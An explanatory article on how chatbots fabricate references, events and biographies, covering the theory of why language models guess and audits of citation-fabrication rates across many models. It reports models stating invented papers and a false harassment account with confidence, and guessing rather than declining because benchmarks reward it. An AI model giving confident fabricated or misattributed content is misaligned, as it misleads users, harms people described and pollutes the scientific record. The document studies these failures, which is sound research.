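# Chatbots as sources of misinformation: invented references, events and biographies, and the harm to people who act on them

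## What chatbots invent and how it reaches people

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022; others include Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. Much of what these programs produce is accurate, but some of it is fabrication, meaning content presented as fact that has no basis in any source. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines it as "plausible but false statements". The plausibility causes the trouble, because a fabricated book title looks like a real one and the answer around it reads the same either way.

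### One answer, four references

Suppose a retired teacher asks a chatbot whether a short afternoon nap improves memory after the age of 65. The chatbot answers in a fluent paragraph that it does, modestly, and cites four papers. The teacher's daughter, a librarian, looks up all four. Every paper, author and journal in this example is fictitious.

| Reference in the answer | What the librarian finds | Term |
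|---|---|---|
| Hallam and Reyes, "Daytime sleep and word recall after sixty-five", *Sleep and Ageing*, 2016 | The paper exists, the details are right, and the nappers in it remembered more words | Sound reference |
| Okoro, Lind and Hallam, "Napping and memory in older adults", *Sleep and Ageing*, 2019 | The journal exists and so does Hallam, but nobody wrote this paper | Fabricated reference |
| Brandt, "Rest and recall in retirement", *Memory Quarterly*, 2011 | The paper exists, but Brandt had a co-author and it came out in another journal in 2013 | Corrupted reference |
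| Sorley, "Sleep habits of retired shift workers", *Sleep and Ageing*, 2018 | The paper exists and the details are right, but Sorley never tested anyone's memory | Unsupported citation |

A fabricated reference is a citation to a paper, book, court case or record that does not exist. A corrupted reference points to a real work but gets details wrong, such as its authors, year or journal. An unsupported citation gives the correct details of a real work, but the work does not contain what the writer cites it for. In all three cases, the claim itself may still be true.

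Emsley (2023), in *ChatGPT*, describes a similar real case. Emsley, who edits the journal *Schizophrenia*, was planning a study of brain changes under antipsychotic drugs. ChatGPT's output suggested looking at the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and Emsley requested supporting literature. The five references it returned included established researchers and reputable journals. The first was a well-known study that did not focus on the thalamus. Emsley could not trace three of the other four by author, title or journal, and the DOIs (the permanent codes publishers attach to articles) led to unrelated work. When Emsley told the program to check one of the wrong references, it returned an apology and a replacement that was also wrong. The next attempt was wrong too.

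Fabricated references look real at a glance because each part is plausible by itself. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), a test of four models, describes the usual patterns: a respected journal or conference paired with a title that appears in no index, surnames from the right field in a combination that matches no paper, a correctly formatted DOI that doesn't resolve, and a title that almost paraphrases a real one.

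The difference between a corrupted citation and a fabricated one is a matter of degree. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, treated a citation with small errors as real if the rest of it clearly pointed to one particular study. This test is workable, but others draw the line elsewhere. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the researcher Ansari sorted 100 "fabricated" citations from papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications, 27 as partial corruptions and the other 7 in three rarer classes. Some of those 27 might count as merely corrupted under the looser test. A fabrication rate, the share of references or statements in a test that turn out to be fabricated, therefore depends on how researchers define fabrication, as well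 as on the model and the question.

Unsupported citations are harder to catch, because looking up the source only confirms that it exists, and someone has to read it to notice the error. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort these citations into nine types. The citing sentence can change a number, reverse a finding, or extend a result about Twitter to all social media. In other cases, the source supports only part of the claim.

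### Answers from memory and answers with search

A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. When the model answers from memory, it does nothing else. Its "memory" is the patterns that training has left in its numerical settings, and it has no catalogue of papers to consult. It produces a reference the same way as any other sentence, by putting together a surname common in the field, a likely year and words that often appear in such titles. The most likely continuation is usually correct for a work that thousands of others cite, but for an obscure work it may be a blend of several works.

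Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call this kind of bibliography "a stochastic recombination of other lists seen in the training data", meaning that the lists are recombined partly by chance. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, describe ChatGPT as a tool for processing language rather than information.

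*Why language models hallucinate*, the research paper accompanying OpenAI's article, reports how three models answered when asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, one of its co-authors. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. The model from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave a different title, from Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, from MIT in 2007. Any of them could be a real dissertation in Kalai's field, but none has the right title or the right year, 2001. OpenAI attributes such errors to standard training, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

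When a chatbot uses search, it first sends a query, retrieves web pages or documents, and adds their text to the question. The model then writes its answer as before, but using this text as well. Wholly invented references can be rare with search. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put medical questions to three widely used chatbots with web search. In 720 answers, they found 23 citations that matched no real publication.

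Chatbots that use search can still pass on false text in several ways. For example, the page they retrieve may be wrong. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary that appears with search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact (Shao, 2025, *New sources of inaccuracy?*).

A chatbot can also summarize an accurate page wrongly. In December 2023 Wachter and colleagues asked Bing's chatbot why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted. Johnson had never been indicted, but the chatbot answered with a scandal and linked to a real *Financial Times* story about the troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. Its answer conflated the two men. The leading question probably contributed to the error.

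The model may also rely on memory even when it has search results. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with search for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. A model relying on search should do equally well on both, and Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the gap as a sign of heavy reliance on memory. Part of the drop comes from slow indexing by search engines, to which they attribute the gap between AI papers from 2025 and those from 2026. In the tests in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, models also fabricated between 3% and 13% of web addresses, even when they had real search results to copy from.

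### False events and false biographies

Chatbots also invent events and biographies, which are harder to check than references. A false event is something that never happened, such as Johnson's indictment. A false biography is an untrue account of a real person's life or conduct. It can be trivial, as when a chatbot gave OpenAI a different birthday for Kalai at each of three attempts, or grave, as when ChatGPT fabricated reports of sexual harassment by a university law professor. Wachter and colleagues cite the professor's case as an example of damage to reputation. False events and biographies may both come with references, real or fabricated, that make them look researched.

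### Deceit, human error and a disputed word

Chatbots can produce misinformation without anyone intending it. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US standards agency, defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people produce or spread unintentionally, while disinformation requires an intent to deceive or cause harm. People can also use language models to deceive. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers used a public model to produce 102 disinformation articles on vaccines and e-cigarettes in 65 minutes. Unlike the falsehoods in those articles, a chatbot's fabrications are not chosen by anyone, but a person who knows that a reference is fabricated and presents it as genuine is spreading disinformation.

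People also get references wrong. A 2015 review of the medical literature, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues cite, put the share of citations that misreport their source at 25.4%, with figures from individual studies ranging from 6.7% to more than 80%. An unsupported citation in a published article is not evidence that a chatbot was involved. But human errors start from a real work that somebody misread or copied carelessly, and readers can ask the writer where the claim came from, whereas a fabricated reference has no real work behind it. Shao argues more broadly that researchers trace human misinformation to bias, motivated reasoning or deceit, none of which explains a falsehood from a system that predicts likely words and holds no beliefs.

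Chatbots' inventions are commonly called "hallucinations", a term many people dislike. Emsley objects that hallucinations are false perceptions, and NIST prefers "confabulation". *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) rejects even the phrase "make up", because it treats a program as if it had a mind.

### From output to harm

NIST describes how false chatbot output leads to harm when users believe it, often because the response is so confident, and then act on it or promote it. In NIST's example, a system generates a summary of a patient's records that contains false information. The summary looks like any other, and a doctor who believes it chooses the wrong treatment, which harms the patient. The doctor could prevent this by checking the original record.

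Chatbots' false statements are believable largely because of how they are presented. Wachter and colleagues point out that chatbot answers rarely express doubt, and that warnings appear apart from the text they apply to, like the notice that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places or facts". They call the result "careless speech". The text doesn't have to claim authority explicitly, as long as an average user would reasonably take it as true.

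Shao names fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone as likely reasons why people accept fabrications, but calls their persuasive power speculative until someone tests it. Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that one could have checked. NIST treats it as a form of automation bias, which is excessive deference to automated systems.

Repeating a chatbot's invention deserves as much attention as acting on it, because the invention then reaches new readers with fewer warnings. If a researcher cites the fabricated nap paper in a review article, the next reader sees it in a journal, under a human author's name and without a disclaimer. Such text can also end up in the training data of later models, a loop that worries Wachter and colleagues.

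Who is harmed depends on where the text goes. It may be the user, as when Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. The person described, such as the law professor, can be harmed without ever using a chatbot if other people believe the text. A lawyer's client or a doctor's patient can be harmed by an answer they neither requested nor saw. The public can be harmed when invented text enters a record it relies on, such as the scientific literature, the case law or an official report. Wachter and colleagues describe this last harm as collective, cumulative and visible only over time, and concede that nobody can yet fully account for it.

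### Which evidence tests which link

Few studies follow misinformation all the way from production to harm. Baydili and colleagues distinguish production, spread, credibility, changed behaviour and clinical harm, and caution that evidence for one stage does not carry over to the next. In one experiment they review, 697 people rated false tweets from an early model, GPT-3, as true more often than false tweets written by humans. The experiment measured belief, so it does not show what those people would have gone on to do.

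| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | Link it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Arguments, some of them mathematical, about how models produce text | Generation | How often people meet fabrications in practice |
| Tests of chatbots | Researchers put set questions to a chatbot and check the answers | Generation, and the form of the output | Whether anyone would believe it |
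| Experiments with readers | Volunteers judge true and false text while researchers record their trust and checking | Presentation and belief | What people do outside the experiment |
| Counts in published records | Researchers search papers or court filings for references that match nothing | Repetition | Who or what produced the reference, and whether it hurt anyone |
| Case reports | A detailed account of one incident | Any link, including damage | How common such incidents are |
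| Surveys | People report their own use, trust and harm | Belief, action and damage, as people remember them | Whether the chatbot was the cause |

Researchers who count fabricated references in published records start with unmatched references, which are those they cannot find in bibliographic databases. Some of these are fabricated, but others are real works that the databases lack or the matching software missed, so the raw count is an upper limit on the fabrications among them. The reliability of a case report depends largely on the source of its facts, which may be the findings of a court or an inquiry, or one side's unproven allegations in a lawsuit.

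## Why a language model invents sources and facts

A language model starts out with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. Some of those documents contain errors, which the model can reproduce. But a model would produce falsehoods even if every document were accurate. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved this for a simplified setting, and much of the later theory builds on their result. (Kalai is the computer scientist whose dissertation three chatbots got wrong.)

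### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. A model that has learned arithmetic can get 17 < 252,395 right without having seen that line in training, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from text about other people. One of Kalai and Vempala's examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn to write such sentences fluently, but almost all of the ones it writes will be false.

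The rate of falsehoods depends on how much the training data leave out. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the missing share from the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the statements in a large random sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next statements from the same source will be new. The share of statements that appear only once is called the monofact rate.

The other factor is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the statements it gives a given probability appear in real text about that often. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration, because a miscalibrated model predicts text less well than it could.

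Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability. The share of false statements in a model's output is no smaller than the monofact rate, minus the model's miscalibration, minus two corrections:

*g*(*H*) ≥ *MF* − *Mis* − 300 |*F*| / |*H*| − 7 / √*n*

Here *g*(*H*) is the false share of the output, *MF* is the monofact rate and *Mis* is the miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. |*F*| is the number of true statements, |*H*| is the number of plausible false ones, and *n* is the number of statements in the training data.

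Suppose the training data contain 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The monofact rate is 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%, so about 20% of the birthdays in new text from the same source would be missing from the training data. A calibrated model must also give such birthdays about 20% of its probability, but it has no information about the dates, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365. So about 20% of the birthdays it produces will be false. A model that only repeated its training statements would avoid these errors, but it would be miscalibrated by at least 20 percentage points, and the lower bound on its error rate would drop to zero.

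This reasoning assumes that the training statements are all true, that they are a random sample of the text the model imitates, and that they give no clues to the missing birthdays. It also assumes a calibrated model that never outputs "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala also leave out the user's question, so the 20% applies to birthdays in freely generated text rather than to answers about a particular person.

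For birthdays, the corrections outweigh the 20%. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the term 300 |*F*| / |*H*| comes to 0.82, and the formula guarantees no minimum error rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a version that suits birthdays better and allows for questions and "I don't know" answers. Their version also guarantees nothing for 10,000 statements, but for 100 million statements with the same share of one-offs, it guarantees a minimum error rate of about 18% for a calibrated model. The 20% is therefore a reasonable expectation for the small example, but close to a proven minimum only for very large collections.

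In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained word-pair models on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Fabrication rose half as fast because miscalibration also grew, which the bound allows for. They also found that repeating as little as 5% of the training examples cut fabrication by up to 40%, because it made the models overconfident about facts in the training data. The result supports Kalai and Vempala's theory, though both of them reviewed the paper for the journal.

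Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid fabrication just by being badly calibrated, even if miscalibration lowers the bound. They use "innovation" for the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably fabricate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone will not prevent this. The key assumption, that unseen true statements look exactly like unseen false ones, is about right for birthdays but wrong for anything a model could infer.

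### Producing statements and judging them

The research paper behind OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in 2025, extends the argument from arbitrary facts to errors of every kind. It does so by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the task of sorting statements, half of them valid and half random plausible errors, into valid and invalid.

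Any language model can do the sorting. One looks up the probability that the model gives to each statement and counts the statement as valid if the probability exceeds a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. The theorem then relates the two error rates:

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |*V*| / |*E*| − *δ*

|*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors, and *δ* is a mild measure of miscalibration. The factor of two arises because errors make up only half of the pile. A falsehood above the threshold therefore carries at most half as much weight in the sorting task as it has in the model's own output. If the model sorts no better than a coin toss, it gets half the pile wrong, and the bound on its output approaches 100%. This is the situation with birthdays that the training data never mention.

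Researchers already understand why sorting fails, and the theorem lets them apply those reasons to text generation. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, and they rarely get country capitals wrong, because these appear so often in training text. Counting letters is hard because models process text in chunks of several letters. When OpenAI's researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. A later DeepSeek model that first spelled out the word got it right.

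### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and accurate. This post-training reduces fabrication but has not eliminated it. OpenAI's researchers blame the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

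If a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or no answer scores 0, a model whose best answer has a 50% chance of being right averages 0.5 points by answering and 0 by declining. Even a blind guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than declining.

Now suppose the examiner wants answers only above 75% confidence. For a threshold *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer should be *t* / (1 − *t*) points, so here it is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The model that is 50% sure now earns 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so it does better to decline. At exactly 75% confidence, it would break even by answering.

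| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, errors cost 1 point | Average score, errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Declining to answer scores 0 in every column.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy by two percentage points, but if a point were deducted for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model would score −4.

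The arithmetic is beyond dispute. The claim that such scoring perpetuates fabrication is weaker, because it depends on how developers respond to leaderboards, which nobody has measured. OpenAI itself released the newer model even though it scored slightly worse on accuracy.

### Why references are especially exposed

The theory of one-off facts does not predict fabricated references. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear repeatedly, on authors' web pages, in CVs and in indexes, so few of them should be one-offs. They see no statistical reason why a model must invent titles. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be how models store what they have learned, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

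A reference is hard to store because only one combination of authors, title, journal, year and page numbers is right. In a field of 1,000 researchers who have each written one paper alone, the names and titles can form a million pairs, of which 1,000 are real. A model that has learned the names and titles, but only loosely which go together, will mostly pair real names with the wrong titles.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives an example from marketing research. When asked for papers on a method of ranking customers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned a paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Two of the surnames come from one real study, the start of the title comes from another, and the journal comes from a third. The rest of the title, the volume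 and the page numbers match no real study.

Niimi then asked the same model for five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and checked all 100 by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 were real papers with wrong details and 17 did not exist. Among the real papers, accuracy rose with citation count (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale), and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the details almost word for word. The sample is small and covers only one field, and citation count only approximates how often a paper appears in the training data, which OpenAI does not publish. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) offers indirect support, because all ten models it audited fabricated more when asked for "recent" papers than for "seminal" ones, which have had longer to accumulate mentions.

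The request itself also pushes the model to guess. Niimi's prompt let the model leave a doubtful detail blank, but required it to list five papers in a strict format without adding any explanation. An earlier account of the experiment, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), acknowledges that this effectively prevented the model from answering "I don't know".

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked each slot, such as author, title and year, separately in about 108,000 references from nine openly available models. Author lists were wrong most often. When the researchers requested fifteen references at a time, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right, while most models did better on titles and years. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, and quality fell sharply after that. Citation style made almost no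 difference. The rigid format matters because every style has slots to fill, however it punctuates them.

Niimi's findings differ from those of Chen's team on which details models learn first. In Niimi's data, the first author's name was among the easiest and the year was the hardest. Chen's team checked whole author lists, which may partly explain the disagreement, but not the difference over years.

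Chen's team also trained simple classifiers to detect wrong details in references from the internal activity of one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each classifier worked well on the part of a reference it was trained on, such as author names, but hardly better than chance on other parts, such as titles or journals. The team then identified small groups of artificial neurons tied to errors in particular parts. Amplifying those neurons produced more errors and suppressing them produced fewer, while switching off random neurons brought no such improvement. This is good evidence that, at least in that model, one part of a reference can go wrong separately from the others.

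### What search changes and what it leaves

Search removes the main cause of invented facts in Kalai and Vempala's theory, because a chatbot that retrieves a web page giving a person's birthday no longer lacks that fact. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to make errors that can be caught by checking its answer against a supplied text, but they note that models still add facts absent from the text, even when told to use only that text.

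If the retired teacher asks the same question about naps and memory with search switched on, the search may return the wrong page, such as a study of napping in schoolchildren. The best response would be to say that the page does not answer the question, but a model may answer from memory instead. OpenAI's researchers note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer.

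The model may also misread the right page, as in Bing's answer about Boris Johnson, or repeat a false one, as in Google's summary about the bees. Copying a false page accurately makes matters worse, and the citation will look perfect because the page does contain the claim.

The remaining failure can occur when a system writes its answer from memory and then looks for pages to attach, because the search only has to find something on the same subject. The teacher then gets an unsupported citation, a working link to a real article on sleep in old age next to a sentence that the article does not support. Search also does little to prevent errors that do not come from missing facts, such as miscounted letters.

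### Declining to answer

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* has a title that overstates its theorem, and the paper warns against reading it as proof that fabrication is inevitable. In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's researchers give a counterexample to the claim of inevitability. A program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. It would be a badly calibrated predictor of text, but users don't need a chatbot to predict text. The bounds therefore apply to base models, which have only been pretrained, and post-training can move a product away from those bounds. GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions did get worse after post-training.

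This reply is correct, but the counterexample is a poor chatbot. It avoids fabrication because it never says anything new, which is the condition that Das and Srivastava identify. People want chatbots to summarize, compare and explain in new sentences. Other theoretical work that OpenAI's researchers cite suggests that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Fabrication is therefore avoidable, but a model that never fabricates will also fail to give some true and useful answers.

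*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both older models, on 50 questions. Instructing the models to decline when evidence was lacking reduced fabrication to 0%, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

Models often contain usable signals that a question has no answer, yet answer anyway. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models just before the first word of a reply. They compared the scores of the most likely word to begin an answer and the most likely word to begin a refusal such as "I don't know". On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% to 41%. Some of these questions came with a passage that lacked the necessary information, as when a search returns the wrong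 page.

Nguyen's team traced this lean to a small set of components, typically about 5% of the total. A model processes text in a series of layers. The components that pushed the model towards answering acted in the earlier layers, while those that pushed it towards declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small add-on program that read the same components was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models at deciding whether to answer or decline. So at least some fabrication happens because the model fails to use information it already has.

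Developers have begun to reward models for declining to answer when they might be wrong. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, and the jump from 1% to 52% of questions declined on SimpleQA shows how much a model's behaviour can change. Kalai and colleagues want the standard benchmarks to reward declining too, by stating the penalty for errors in each question. They tried this with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers differ.

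Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised all four scores. With stated penalties of three or nine points and no safeguard, every model scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

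Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be. A model that declines when it should on a test that spells out the penalty for wrong answers may still guess when someone simply asks for four papers about naps. Their three categories of right, wrong and declined also exclude hedged answers such as "I would guess", which a careful person would often give.

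## How often chatbots give wrong references when tested

In most tests of chatbot references, researchers send the same prompts to every model, search bibliographic databases for each reference in the answers, and report the share they could not find. The result depends partly on the prompt, which can require ten references or allow none, and partly on how closely a title must match a database record to count as found.

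In one of the first careful tests, in 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Of the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors, so only about 62% of GPT-4's references were real and free of substantive errors. Both models wrote the reviews without looking up sources, and OpenAI has long since replaced them.

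How often a chatbot invents references also depends on the topic. Linardon and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on mental health research. According to Naser, they found that it fabricated 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. These conditions probably appear less often in training text.

### Ten models and 69,557 references

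Naser's own audit is much larger. It tested ten models from six developers with the same prompts, on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology. A program extracted 69,557 references from the answers and looked for them in three databases. It scored each reference out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything below 80 as "hallucinated". By that measure, the share of hallucinated references ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across the models.

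A threshold of 80 is strict. Suppose a chatbot cites the real nap paper by Hallam and Reyes, but gets the year wrong and changes one word of the title. The reference would score about 65 and count as hallucinated, although a librarian would find the paper in a minute. Naser also calculated the rates with a threshold of 65.

| Model | Share scoring below 80 | Share scoring below 65 |
|---|---|---|
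| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| All references | 41.7% | 17.4% |

The right-hand column is closer to a count of fabricated references, because the left-hand column includes many corrupted ones. Naser had another model recheck a sample using web search. Of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, 71 were real, and of 75 that scored below 65, 8 were real. Naser calls the rates conservative because of this, but counting real references as "hallucinated" makes the rates too high.

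The rate was 74.1% for requests for "recent" papers and 55.0% for requests for "seminal" papers, but only 41.7% for all references. An average of two groups can't be lower than both, so the two figures must leave out a large group of references with a much lower rate. Those references probably came from prompts that supplied a list of papers and told the model to pick five, which it could do by copying rather than from memory. If about 45,000 references came from memory, half of them under each wording, and the other 24,500 came from the lists without error, the overall rate would be 42%. The paper doesn't say which references the two figures cover, so this explanation is an inference.

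If the models copied some references rather than recalling them, the rates for individual models understate how often they fabricate from memory. Strict matching, however, overstates how often they fabricate. The comparison between "recent" and "seminal" papers is more reliable, because all ten models did worse on "recent" ones.

Naser also reports that the models gave no references in 3,030 answers when nobody requested any, and concludes that requesting references causes the fabrication. However, the instructions for those answers included the sentence "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references." The result shows that the models can follow that instruction, but it is weak evidence of how they respond when a user doesn't mention references.

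All ten models answered without search, and the study left out the largest models and those that specialize in long reasoning. Newer versions were not always better. OpenAI's small model improved from 45.3% to 11.4% between generations, while Anthropic's small model, Haiku, worsened from 48.8% to 56.8%.

### The same models in a different test

For *GHOSTCITE* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and obtained 331,809 that they could check. They counted a reference as invalid if they could find no title at least 90% similar to the one given. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek's model to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

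Xu and colleagues checked their results better than Naser did. They examined by hand 400 of the references flagged as invalid and confirmed 392. The other eight were mostly websites and similar sources, or papers that the databases index poorly. But their prompts were harsher, demanding 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in a rigid format. On artificial intelligence, every reference from xAI's Grok 4 was invalid, and most combined pieces of the example papers in the prompt. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of what happens in real use.

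Two models appear in both tests. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 28.9% in Naser's test to 14.2% in this one, while Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 33.5% to 45.8%. Rankings of models from a single test are therefore not very reliable unless the gaps are very large.

Both tests found that references to recent work were wrong more often. In the data from Xu and colleagues, 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The latest dates fall after the end of the models' training data, so a model without search could hardly have cited papers from that time correctly.

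### Checking one model with another

Naser's most useful finding for readers may be that a reference is more likely to be real when more than one model produces it. Of the titles that only one model produced, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models produced and 95.6% of those that three or more produced. Repeating the question to a single model also helped identify real references. Of the references that appeared in only one of three attempts, 28.6% were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

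This makes sense if a model has a stable record of a famous paper but makes up an invented one anew each time. Other results fit that explanation. Xu and colleagues found that valid references recurred across repeated runs much more often than invalid ones. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models published passages that had contained a fabricated reference, and the models hardly ever produced the same fabrication again.

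The 16.5% is probably too low, though. A real title with one wrong word will rarely match another model's version, so corrupted references tend to end up in the group that only one model produced. The figures for agreement may be too high. If they include the prompts with lists of papers, the models agreed partly because they were choosing from the same list.

Even if the filter works as well as Naser reports, it favours famous papers and discards real but obscure ones, which are often what a researcher needs help finding. It also can't detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

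Another option is to ask a model directly whether a reference is real. Xu and colleagues tried this with 50 valid and 50 invalid references and allowed the models to search. The 13 models got 38% right on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. A newer model, GPT-5.5, did far better in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), catching 93.8% of faulty references on average and recognizing about 94% of the real ones. The two studies used different references, so better models may not explain all of the difference. GPT-5.5 was still poor at admitting uncertainty. In one category of references, the evidence was too thin to settle the matter, and the model recognized this only 3.9% of the time.

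### Newer models without search

Topaz and colleagues ran the most recent large test of answers from memory in April and July 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked 26 models, dating from March 2023 to May 2026, to supply it. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper in any of four indexes, and recorded refusals separately.

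Across all 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a fabricated reference and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% fabricated and 31.8% fully correct. Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral.

Opus 4.8 had a low rate largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests, replying that it could not supply reliable details. When it did answer, it fabricated references 21.3% of the time, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined. Which model is better depends on whether a user would rather have no reference or a doubtful one.

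Even the best models often gave corrupted references. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, but got every detail right in only 48.1%. The highest score for fully correct references was 54.6%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Once a model had found a real paper, it nearly always gave the correct journal and year. The errors were mainly in the author list, typically a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. A reader who checks only the title and first author would miss them.

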